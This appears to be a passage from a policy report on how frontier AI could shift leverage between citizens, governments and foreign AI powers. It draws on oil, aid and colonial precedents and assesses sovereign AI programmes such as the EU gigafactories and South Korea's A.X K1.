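Some people concerned about AI risk extend the view that citizens will lose leverage before governments do. They argue that AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state, will happen first in developing countries that use frontier AI but don't produce it.

The argument starts from the premise that a supplier's safeguards may protect other countries less well than its own. An American developer answers to American law and public opinion, so it has stronger reasons to prevent its models from helping someone seize power in the United States than in another country. In its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance, Anthropic insisted on protections for Americans that did not extend to people in other countries.

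A foreign government or company may also want a coup to succeed, for example because the plotters have promised it mineral rights, market access or diplomatic support. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president after his land reform had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. More recently, The Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents.

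Finally, plotters and their suppliers could learn from each attempt. Methods that worked against a poorly defended government might later work against a better defended one, including the government of an AI power.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies exclusive access to advanced AI as a major danger. A head of state who had it could get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the army, producing propaganda and finding weak points in the constitution. This partly supports the argument about developing countries, because a president there might be the only person with access to a frontier model. But the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of its competitors, and that project would almost certainly be in the United States or China. On that reasoning, the first AI-enabled coup could just as well happen in an AI power.

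Poorer countries also have fewer systems that an AI could take over. If human soldiers still hold the capital, a coup plotter has to persuade them. Coups have long been more common in poorer countries, so the first to involve AI may well happen there even if AI makes little difference to the outcome. Foreign suppliers can also arm both sides of a conflict. Abungu and colleagues mention accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have supplied drones and other weapons to the warring factions in Sudan.

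The argument is therefore more convincing about slow repression than about sudden coups. An elected president who already controls the police can buy surveillance tools, weaken the opposition and win the next election without an AI army. If a foreign supplier did put a new ruler in power, his citizens would lose leverage at once, but he would depend on the supplier from the start, because it could switch off the systems that protected him and he would have few domestic supporters.

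### Both lose together

In the third sequence, a collapse in wages costs citizens and their government leverage at the same time. Employers replace a large share of the workforce with foreign AI, and those workers can no longer threaten to strike. The treasury loses the taxes on their wages and has to support them, so the government can no longer afford to subsidise its own industries, build data centres or hold out through a long dispute with an AI power.

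*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to arguing for this sequence, though its author calls it fairly speculative. It extends the argument about workers to countries, claiming that smaller ones have influence abroad because larger ones gain from trading with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, could end that dependence along with the need for labour. If one country's AI made almost everything more cheaply, that country would gain less from trade and have less reason to keep to shared rules.

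Governments and citizens might still lose leverage at different times. A threat to automate can hold down wages while everyone still has a job, so workers may lose bargaining power a year or two before the treasury sees a drop in revenue. Some governments would also keep their leverage abroad even if wages collapsed. The Netherlands, for example, could lose half its income tax revenue and still have leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. Governments and citizens are more likely to lose leverage together in a country whose main strengths are a large workforce and a large consumer market, because both strengths lose value when wages fall.

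### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical budget shows how leverage can move from residents to a foreign patron. Suppose a government spends 100 a year. Before AI, residents supply 80 through taxes on their pay and spending, and other local sources, such as ports and state companies, supply 20. Wages then collapse and residents can supply only 30, leaving a gap of 50 that a foreign patron may or may not fill.

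| | From residents | From other local sources | From the patron | Total | Lost in a full tax strike | Lost if the patron stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80% | 0% |
| After, without a patron | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 60% | 0% |
| After, with a patron | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30% | 50% |

The patron's money reduces residents' leverage more than the collapse in wages does. A government without a patron is poor, but a full tax strike would still cost it more than half its budget. If a patron replaces the lost revenue, the government can spend as much as before, and a strike would take only 30% of its budget. A government that has just lost half its revenue will be tempted to accept the money, so a country that starts in the third sequence could soon have a ruler who needs the patron more than the public.

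A government can come to depend more on its foreign patron than on its residents long before work becomes worthless. If the patron replaces lost taxes one for one, then once residents' taxes have halved from 80 to 40, the patron also contributes 40. If taxes fall further, the government would lose more money if the patron cut it off than if residents stopped paying taxes.

In practice the patron would have the advantage even earlier. Employers and shops collect most taxes, so residents can withhold them only by stopping work or spending less, and millions would have to do so together. The patron can cut its payments with a single decision, and saves money by doing so. It can also threaten a small cut, such as 5 out of 50, and restore the money when the government complies.

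The table leaves out the damage an AI power can do without paying a government anything. In a country where the government loses first, residents still supply 80 in taxes. If a quarter of that comes from businesses that can't operate without foreign AI, a cut-off would cost the treasury 20. A tax strike would cost it 80, so the government would still have more to fear from its own people.

The figures also don't show whether the patron pays for market access, as in Lee's bargain, or for something else it wants from the country.

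### What oil money did to democracy

Oil revenue offers the largest body of evidence on what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. The political scientist Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested its effect with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

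democracy score = b × fuel exports five years earlier + effects of mineral exports, income, religion, OECD membership, the year and the earlier democracy score

Fuel exports are measured as a percentage of national output, and the estimate of b was −0.035. Nigeria's fuel exports were about 45% of its output, so its predicted score after five years is about 1.6 points lower than it would be without oil. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect for each percentage point, so countries that hope to sell rare minerals to AI powers could face the same problem. However, Botswana, which relied on minerals more than any other state in Ross's data, has held competitive elections since independence.

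Ross considered three explanations and found at least some support for each. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, so fewer people demand a say. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Oil-based growth may not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise. Each explanation has a counterpart in the citizens-first sequence.

Ross's study controls for only a few of the many ways in which oil states differ from other states. In a footnote, he reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times.

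Haber and Menaldo based their challenge on that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew, and found no general tendency to do so. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited politically or been unaffected, and that the other eight might have suffered.

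*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger ones. The result held with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 states. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same years, so oil could still have held its producers back.

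They attribute this to a change in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies owned most of the oil industry outside the West and kept most of the profit. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, which gave rulers a large income that did not depend on their people.

A country that pays licence fees to an American AI developer resembles an oil state of the 1950s, where foreigners took the profit. Its government still needs its people's taxes, so citizens should keep their leverage over it. A country whose ruler receives payments from an AI power is more like the later oil states.

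The evidence for that distinction is decent but not conclusive. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, so it is hard to tell whether governments receiving the money mattered more than the increase in the amount. Ross was also defending his own finding.

Oil differs from AI in two ways that affect whether governments or citizens lose leverage first. A government with oil in its own territory can sell to another buyer if the first one makes demands, but a government that depends on a patron's payments lacks that independence. Oil states also still needed people in their armies and ministries, as Drago and Laine point out.

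Rulers with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* cites Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child mortality from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they see a serious threat to their power. Oman's sultan had fought a left-wing rebellion in the 1970s and had good reason to want popular support. Citizens who could still rebel therefore kept some leverage after their taxes stopped mattering. AI policing could do more harm than foreign money alone because it could stop them from rebelling.

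### Aid and elected governments with few choices

Foreign aid is more like an AI power's support than oil is, because donors attach conditions and can stop paying. In *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006) reviewed research on aid and state-building in sub-Saharan Africa and argued that aid meant to help a country develop may weaken the institutions it needs to do so. A government that gets much of its budget from donors has less reason to build a good tax system or bargain with taxpayers. They did not test this with new data, and donors give more to countries whose institutions are already weak, so the review can't show how much of the weakness aid caused.

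This argument treats aid like oil money. The economist Mkandawire (2010), in *Aid, Accountability, and Democracy in Africa*, thinks it misses the main difference, which is that a government that depends on aid answers to foreigners, while an oil-rich ruler may answer to nobody. African governments often responded more carefully to donors, who had their own taxpayers to satisfy, than to the people who elected them.

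In the early years of Africa's democratic wave, about 60% of African countries received aid worth more than a tenth of national output. Export prices had fallen, debts had grown and private lenders had withdrawn. Once the Cold War ended, governments could no longer play donors off against each other. Donors wanted free-market reforms and worried that elected politicians would reverse them, so they pressed for central banks and road authorities that parliaments did not control. Donors also drafted policy documents that governments presented as their own. Members of parliament found it easier to let finance ministry officials satisfy the donors than to argue. Mkandawire calls the results "choiceless democracies".

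This is the best precedent for governments losing leverage before their citizens do. People elected their governments, but the main economic decisions came from elsewhere. New democracies even followed donors' preferred policies more strictly than older ones did. Mkandawire suggests this was because elected governments feared what voters would do if aid stopped, so donors could demand more from them than from dictators.

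African governments later regained some of their freedom. Export prices improved, China and India offered other sources of trade and finance, voters became more assertive, and fewer countries needed as much aid. A government can therefore recover leverage it has lost abroad if its citizens keep their leverage at home. The recovery also depended on having another supplier, and a country that relied on American AI would have one only if China had comparable AI to sell.

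In Ethiopia, by contrast, the rulers kept considerable leverage over foreign aid donors, though their own citizens had little influence over them. *Aid, accountability and institution building in Ethiopia* examines $40 billion of aid over two decades. The aid reduced extreme poverty, but it also made a state run by a narrow group more capable, while private companies and independent civic groups stayed weak. The five main donors wanted a regional ally as well as less poverty, and the rulers used both aims to get more money.

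The aid analogy has limits. Most donors wanted poor people to become healthier and better educated, if only to justify the spending to their own voters. An AI power might not care whether they do. Aid also didn't replace workers, so recipient governments still depended on their farmers, teachers and soldiers.

### Indian princes under British protection

From the late 1790s, the East India Company, the British trading company that was conquering much of India, offered Indian rulers subsidiary alliances. The ruler let Company troops into his territory and paid for them in cash or land. He also accepted a British official at his court and gave up independent relations with other powers. In return, the Company defended him. Hyderabad signed such a treaty in 1798. Awadh, in northern India, gave up about half its territory under an 1801 treaty.

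An Indian prince who signed a subsidiary alliance with the East India Company lost most of his leverage over the British, because their troops were now the main army in his state. His subjects also lost leverage over him. Thomas Munro, a senior Company administrator, complained in 1817 that the system removed the usual remedies for bad government in India, which were a palace coup, a rebellion or a foreign conquest. British troops protected the prince from all three, so he could neglect his people more safely.

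Yet the prince still needed their money, and more of it than before, because he had to pay the British. In the illustrative budget, this would mean that residents supplied most of the 100 but foreign troops made it hard for them to withhold any of it. If a country spends its taxes on foreign AI policing, its people could end up in the same position, with little leverage even though the treasury depends on them.

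The Company remained a threat to the princes it protected. In 1856 it annexed the rest of Awadh, citing the ruler's bad government, though its own troops had helped keep him and his predecessors in power.

The Company, however, had a use for the population because it wanted land and the taxes from it, while an AI power might want neither. Indian subjects also had no vote to lose, and the Company relied on soldiers living in India to keep control. An AI supplier can cut off its service remotely, but this can depose a ruler only if the ruler's security depends on that service.

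### Egypt under its creditors

Egypt's government lost control of its finances, and its people then tried to take some of it back. Its ruler, Khedive Ismail, had borrowed heavily in Europe, and in April 1876 he suspended payments. Within months, a commission of European creditors was collecting revenue for the debt, and a British and a French controller were supervising the budget. In 1878, a British finance minister and a French minister of public works joined the cabinet. Ismail dismissed them the next year with support from landowners and army officers, many of whom had lost pay to budget cuts. Britain and France then got the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's nominal overlord, to remove him.

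By 1880 about half of Egypt's revenue went to its debt. A movement of officers, landowners and others, led by Colonel Ahmed Urabi, forced the new khedive to call an assembly in 1881. The assembly asked to vote only on the part of the budget not reserved for creditors, but the British and French controllers objected even to that. In the summer of 1882 Britain bombarded Alexandria, defeated Urabi's army and occupied the country, with the khedive on its side.

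The occupation ended the domestic challenge. As long as Egyptian soldiers and taxpayers had leverage over their government, they could use it against the foreigners who controlled the money, so the foreigners had a reason to help the khedive against his own people. A sequence in which the government loses leverage first may therefore be unstable. Citizens may eventually push their government into resisting the AI power, or the AI power may help the government resist its citizens.

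An AI power would have less need to control the population than Egypt's creditors had. The creditors could get their money only from Egyptian taxpayers, and Britain also cared about the Suez Canal. A developer that loses a small market can sell its compute elsewhere. Urabi's movement also did not represent a modern electorate, since most Egyptians had no part in choosing the assembly.

Both historical cases are single episodes that happen to resemble the AI problem. They show that a sequence is possible, but not how often it would happen.

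### What decides the order

The evidence suggests that the order differs by country. In a stable democracy such as Germany, the government would probably lose leverage first, because elections and courts protect citizens against their own government but not against foreign powers. In an autocracy with minerals that AI powers want, citizens would probably lose leverage first. In a country such as the Philippines, which exports office work and controls no supply that AI powers depend on, both are more likely to lose leverage together. These judgements rest on weak analogies, and four conditions could change them.

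There is much more evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power than that it makes democracies collapse. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Results also differ between regions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. An established democracy that starts receiving foreign AI money may therefore keep its elections, as Norway did with oil, but a country where one party already controls the courts and the police is in much more danger.

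Citizens' leverage depends partly on who receives the foreign money. Payments to a president's office reduce the government's need for citizens most directly. Payments to a treasury that parliament controls do less harm, because voters can still influence how the government spends them. If the money went to companies and workers, for example through contracts for machine parts, the government would have to tax them to get any of it and would have a reason to keep them productive. An AI power could also bypass the government and pay households, but they would then depend on a foreign state in which they had no vote.

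**Whom the AI power bargains with.** An AI power can reach a deal faster with a small group around the ruler than with a parliament, and the ruler can trade away his citizens' interests for his own security. Mkandawire quotes an American aid official who complained that agreements "reached behind closed doors are now openly debated in parliaments". Those debates gave citizens some leverage. If parliament has to approve any deal on AI access, the AI power must offer something that voters will accept, or threaten them all. But if the interior ministry can buy a policing system under a secret contract, citizens may lose their leverage before they know about the negotiation.

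The order depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Slow progress makes governments more likely to lose leverage first, because companies and ministries have time to become dependent on foreign systems while most people still have jobs. An AI power can then cut off access in an evening, while a tax base takes years to shrink and voters may have to wait four or five years for an election. A rapid collapse in wages would hurt workers and government revenue at almost the same time, and the government would have little time to look for another AI power to support it.

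Fast change may also make coups more likely. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, from the London School of Economics, describes a project in which master's students studied four decades of data from 150 countries. They found that rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups better than long-run conditions alone. The finding is a correlation, and none of those shifts involved AI replacing workers. Still, it suggests that a country that loses a third of its wages in three years is at greater risk of a coup than one that loses the same share over thirty.

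*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is more hopeful about slow change because people could watch the problem develop, understand it better and respond, perhaps with help from AI. The notes are mostly about the United States and China, where a few officials and executives would hold most of the power. In a country without frontier AI, the response would have to come from a government that might already need a foreign supplier's permission to act. Slow change would help its citizens only if they acted while they still had jobs, taxes and votes to bargain with.

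## What would national sovereign AI change?

Governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier's permission can try to bring some of the AI they use under their own control. Such policies, usually called sovereign AI, may cover chips, data centres, models or data. Much of the early enthusiasm came from Nvidia, which sells the chips. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), cites reports that sovereign AI projects now bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

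### What a country can own

An AI service rests on several layers, and a country may own some of them without the others.

| Layer | What a country gains by owning it | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Steady power for data centres, and something to offer foreign investors | Chips, and often turbines, transformers or fuel |
| Chips | Control over the scarcest input, if it can both design and make them | Chip-making machines, materials and design software |
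| Data centres | Its own law governs the site, and installed machines keep running in a dispute | Replacement chips and often cloud software |
| Models | A system that no foreigner can withdraw, and better handling of local languages | Chips to train and run the model, and often a foreign model to start from |
| Data | Control over public records, and something foreign developers may want | A developer able to train a good model on it |
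| Applications | Local profits, and knowledge of how customers work | Whichever model the application uses |

A country with cheap power, good data and its own software companies still has no AI service if it can't get chips. Ratings that count the layers in which a country is strong can hide this. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from Brookings and a Brussels think tank, finds EU members leading in every layer except computing hardware and puts the EU in the same top group as the United States and China. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* rates countries on how much they control and how well they could withstand a shock, and puts the EU below South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The second ranking seems to reflect leverage better, because Europe's missing layer limits what it can do with the rest.

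Owning a model is most useful where control matters more than ability. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, gives the example of Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's models. Countries can also trade data for access to foreign AI. Iceland did this with OpenAI, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, although a country can trade the same data only once.

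A country that controls a larger share of its AI computing power isn't always better off. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a nation's AI computing power that it controls itself. A country with 10 units of its own and 90 rented from abroad scores 10%. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its score rises to 100% while its computing power falls by 90%. The paper pairs this measure with one for total computing power, which would show the loss, but a government that reported only the share could present the cutoff as a success.

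### A data centre on home soil

Suppose Portugal moves its hospital records, and the AI that reads them, into a new data centre outside Lisbon that runs an American model on Nvidia chips. The move changes jurisdiction, meaning whose courts and officials can give binding orders about the machines and data. Portuguese police can guard the building, and Portuguese judges can decide who may see the records. But the chips and the model still come from companies that must obey the US government, so Portugal's supply of both is no safer than before.

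Even jurisdiction changes only partly if an American company runs the site, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that such companies hold abroad. Microsoft, Google and Amazon therefore sell "sovereign" clouds, which Meinhardt and colleagues sort into three types. In the first, the American company runs everything but adds safeguards, such as letting customers hold the encryption keys. In the second, a local company usually runs the cloud on American software. The French firm S3NS, which the defence company Thales mostly owns, does this with Google's technology. The third type is disconnected from the supplier's worldwide network and mainly serves armed forces and intelligence agencies.

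The table compares these three with an open-weight model running on locally operated machines. The answers are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these arrangements in a real dispute.

| Arrangement | Could US authorities get the data? | Could a US order stop the service? | Could a US order stop new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company runs the cloud | Yes, unless only the customer can decrypt it | Yes, quickly | Yes |
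| Local company runs American software | With much more difficulty | Probably not at once, but it could end updates and support | Yes |
| Disconnected cloud | With great difficulty | Probably not at once | Yes |
| Local company runs an open-weight model | With great difficulty | No | Yes |

The US government could block deliveries of new chips in every case. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer arrived late because of US export controls on Nvidia's products. A country's existing chips would keep working, but its share of the world's AI compute would shrink. If it started with 4% and everyone else doubled their capacity each year, it would have about 1% after two years without deliveries, even if none of its chips failed.

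A country could lose a closed foreign model much faster. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a copy of Fable 5 in Lisbon would presumably have gone offline too. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one. Companies can also withdraw for their own reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

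Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that buying sovereign AI products from foreign vendors mostly changes the form of a country's dependence on them, and sometimes deepens it. For example, a government that builds its systems on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a competitor. They reviewed public announcements by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI up to June 2026, and counted only products the companies marketed as sovereign. They found Nvidia "AI factories" in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI country programmes. A smaller sample of local suppliers also relied on foreign chips, cloud software or models.

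The method shows what companies sell, but can't show whether a cloud would keep running after an American order. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to Stanford HAI. The main finding contradicts their marketing, so the money probably didn't shape it, though the advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits them.

### What governments have built

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the fullest list of government sovereign AI projects. It includes a project if the government has committed resources to it, wants domestic AI for a national purpose, and spends a meaningful amount. If the budget is public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. The index excludes the United States, China, and ordinary purchases of commercial AI.

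As of June 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the EU. India had 11, more than any other country, while 40% of the countries had only one. Of the projects, 59% build or provide computing infrastructure, 32% focus on models and 9% on data. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of the projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to at least 45% of infrastructure projects, and the true share is probably higher because many entries don't list the chips used. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and June, but this could reflect less disclosure, less dependence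 or both.

Governments have more independence in models, and some are building theirs from scratch because they fear being cut off. About 40% of model projects now start from scratch. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity. A $4.2 million computing centre at the University of Cape Town and a $3.54 billion programme in Abu Dhabi each count as one project. The investment totals are also uncertain because they mix money that governments have spent with money they have only announced.

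### Choosing what to depend on

Since no country can own every layer of the AI stack, governments must choose which dependencies to accept. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies: specialising in something other countries need, aligning with one AI power, joining with other countries to share costs and bargain together, or hedging by using several suppliers.

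Specialising means putting money into one or two fields and stopping foreigners from buying the best firms. Chatham House regrets that Britain let Google buy DeepMind, the London AI company, in 2014 for just over $500 million. A country that aligns with a foreign AI power should get its access guarantees in writing and keep enough experts at home to check what it is buying. Hedging requires the most skill, because the government has to buy systems that work with competing products, set money aside, and agree terms with a second supplier before the first one fails.

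Japan, Chatham House's example of hedging, also shows the strategy's limits. It buys from American cloud companies, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models. However, it relies on Nvidia for chips, so it has an alternative if a model developer leaves, but not if Washington stops chip exports. The paper gives examples like this one but doesn't compare results between countries, so it can't show which strategy works best.

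Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping alternatives in the layers of the AI stack where a single supplier could otherwise halt everything. Countries would store spare chips, write software that can move between clouds, and keep an open-weight model ready. Spare chips are useful because a country can't stockpile AI services before a crisis as it can oil, a contrast Leicht draws in *Import Imperatives*. But stored chips lose value as better ones appear.

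Tanner and colleagues give similar advice, which they call "managed interdependence". They suggest that each government list its dependencies layer by layer, fix those it can afford to fix, and spread the rest among several suppliers. Both Brookings and its Brussels partner receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose sales if governments tried to do without them. But CNAS's project records show that even governments that want independence keep buying American technology.

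### Four programmes

The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are large data centres for training and running AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. These figures are measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a site with newer chips would need fewer.

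The EU's AI Gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, including at least €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction directly. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, and member states must at least match both sums.

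Investors have not hurried to bid for the EU's AI gigafactories. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but Brussels had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This proves little on its own, because bidders often wait until the last days. The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). For the smaller ones it is 4 February 2027, because some governments still have to find their share of the funding, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and see the sites open within 18 months.

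The gigafactories would change which laws apply to AI infrastructure much more than who supplies it. A company under EU control must coordinate each gigafactory, and European law will govern its core data. But the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the chips. American cloud companies may also be the main early customers, and the sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they run there.

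South Korea has already delivered something. Its government chose five teams to build national models and gave them money, data and computing support. One team, under the telecoms company SK Telecom, published A.X K1 with a licence that lets anyone use or change it. CNAS's entry gives enough detail to estimate the effort. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

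SK Telecom's A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Schwab and colleagues use to mark the frontier. SK Telecom needed at most 1,536 Nvidia chips and about 73 days. A country can therefore train a usable model of its own with a small fraction of the computing that the leaders use, though still on American chips.

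Japan's Noetra is developing AI for robots and factories rather than chatbots. It has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG, and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than the H100. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so the companies can improve a shared model without handing over their records. Noetra expects a general model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030, so nobody can judge its results yet.

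The American company Oracle already runs a sovereign AI cloud for Abu Dhabi's government on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 per chip, so the budget presumably covers much more than the chips.

| Programme | Money | Computing capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | At least 600,000 H100 equivalents across seven full-size sites | Still waiting to choose builders |
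| South Korea, A.X K1 | Not disclosed | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for training | Published |
| Japan, Noetra | 44 investors, amounts not stated | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubins planned | First main model due around 2028 |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | $3.54 billion | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells | In operation |

American projects are far larger than European ones. Leicht uses gigawatts to measure the clusters due to open in the United States in 2026. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them, or the equivalent of many more if it used newer chips. All seven European sites, at their minimum full size, would have 600,000 chips in total. The EU's €30 billion over several years is about $35 billion. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, or about $35 billion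 every 18 days.

A large gigafactory could still train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations if one project had the whole site to itself, since 100,000 H100s at typical efficiency could perform that many in about a month. By the time the site opens, frontier models will probably be trained with far more. Such a site could give Europe a useful fallback, but hardly a competitor to the best American models.

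### Protecting domestic AI or insuring against a cut-off

Leicht warns that firms forced to use worse AI end up needing protection themselves, which applies when a government makes people use the domestic system. He also argues that a national champion fails slowly, and that a minister who has put a few hundred million into one will keep hearing that the work is going well. Admitting the mistake would embarrass her, so she waits another year and puts off negotiating for foreign AI.

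Leicht also separates three risks that call for different remedies. A supplier may raise its prices, which matters less to customers who can easily switch. It may run short of capacity and serve its own country first, so buyers need suppliers in several places and perhaps some compute at home. Or it may cut a country off entirely. To guard against a cutoff, Leicht accepts that governments should have secure computing for national security, and that allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback. He would limit support for that developer and let everyone else import AI freely.

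The reply to his objection is that a second-best system is insurance, which people don't judge by how it performs in a normal year. An earlier example helps show how strong this reply is. In it, foreign AI raised a country's income from 100 to 110, and a cut-off reduced it to 95 without a fallback or 108 with a good one. The example here assumes that the fallback costs 0.2 a year (about $3.6 billion for a country with an income of $2 trillion) and ignores the cost of switching.

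| Policy | Income in a normal year | Income in a year of cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Import the best AI with no fallback | 110 | 95 |
| Import the best AI and pay for a fallback | 109.8 | 107.8 |
| Make everyone use the domestic system | 108 | 108 |

On average, the fallback is worth its cost if the chance of a cut-off is above about 1.5% a year. Making everyone use the domestic system is better than importing without a fallback only if that chance is above 13%, and better than importing with one only if it is above 90%. If domestic AI fell further behind and income under this requirement was 105, even importing without a fallback would be better on average unless the chance was above a third. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a fallback than to make everyone use the domestic system.

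This result depends on whether the fallback is ready. If hospitals and firms had never used the domestic system, a sudden switch might leave income at 99.8 instead of 107.8. Compulsion would then be better than the fallback if the risk were above 18%. A government can reduce this problem, without closing its market, by using the domestic system every day for some important work, such as tax records or court documents. Its staff would then know how to run the system and could help others switch.

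Supporting a national developer as insurance against a cut-off may also become more expensive if, as Leicht expects, it gets harder to follow the frontier cheaply. Downloading an open-weight model would cost far less, as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. No one knows how likely a cut-off is, and the June suspension was too short and narrow to be a good guide to the risk of losing all American AI for a year.

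Brookings goes further than Leicht and proposes that governments commit a share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics to suppliers from a group of middle powers. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on purchases, and 0.5% of that would equal the whole public contribution to the gigafactories. Leicht's argument is weaker for some of these purchases, because a power grid or a public hospital, unlike a toolmaker, has few foreign customers to lose if its AI is worse. Taxpayers and patients would still be worse off if the AI were worse.

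### Who gets the leverage

Even a successful programme may bring leverage home from Washington without giving any of it to citizens.

| Programme | The government against the AI power | Citizens against their government |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Somewhat stronger once sites open, because installed machines survive a cut-off | Little direct change |
| South Korea, A.X K1 | Slightly stronger, because a fallback model already exists | Slightly stronger, because anyone with enough compute can run the model |
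| Japan, Noetra | Possibly much stronger, if foreigners come to need its industrial AI | Weaker, if robots replace many workers |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | More control over data, but close dependence on Oracle and Nvidia | Probably weaker, because the state needs fewer officials |

*These are judgements about likely effects, since none of the programmes has yet gone through a dispute.*

Sovereign AI can give voters in a democracy more influence by making their government less afraid of a foreign supplier. If hospitals could keep running on domestic AI, a prime minister could keep a tax that voters had chosen to impose on foreign AI companies, even if Washington threatened to cut off access. This helps citizens only while they can still vote her out. In an emirate without free elections, sovereign AI would protect the ruler from foreign pressure, but residents would have as little say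 as before.

Workers gain much less from sovereign AI. Tax clerks whom AI has replaced have no power to strike, whether the AI runs in Virginia or outside Lisbon. The few engineers who keep a national data centre running might gain that power. Noetra could affect workers more than the other programmes because it aims to automate physical work. Japan may welcome the help because its population is ageing, but a factory owner with capable robots has less reason to give in to a union.

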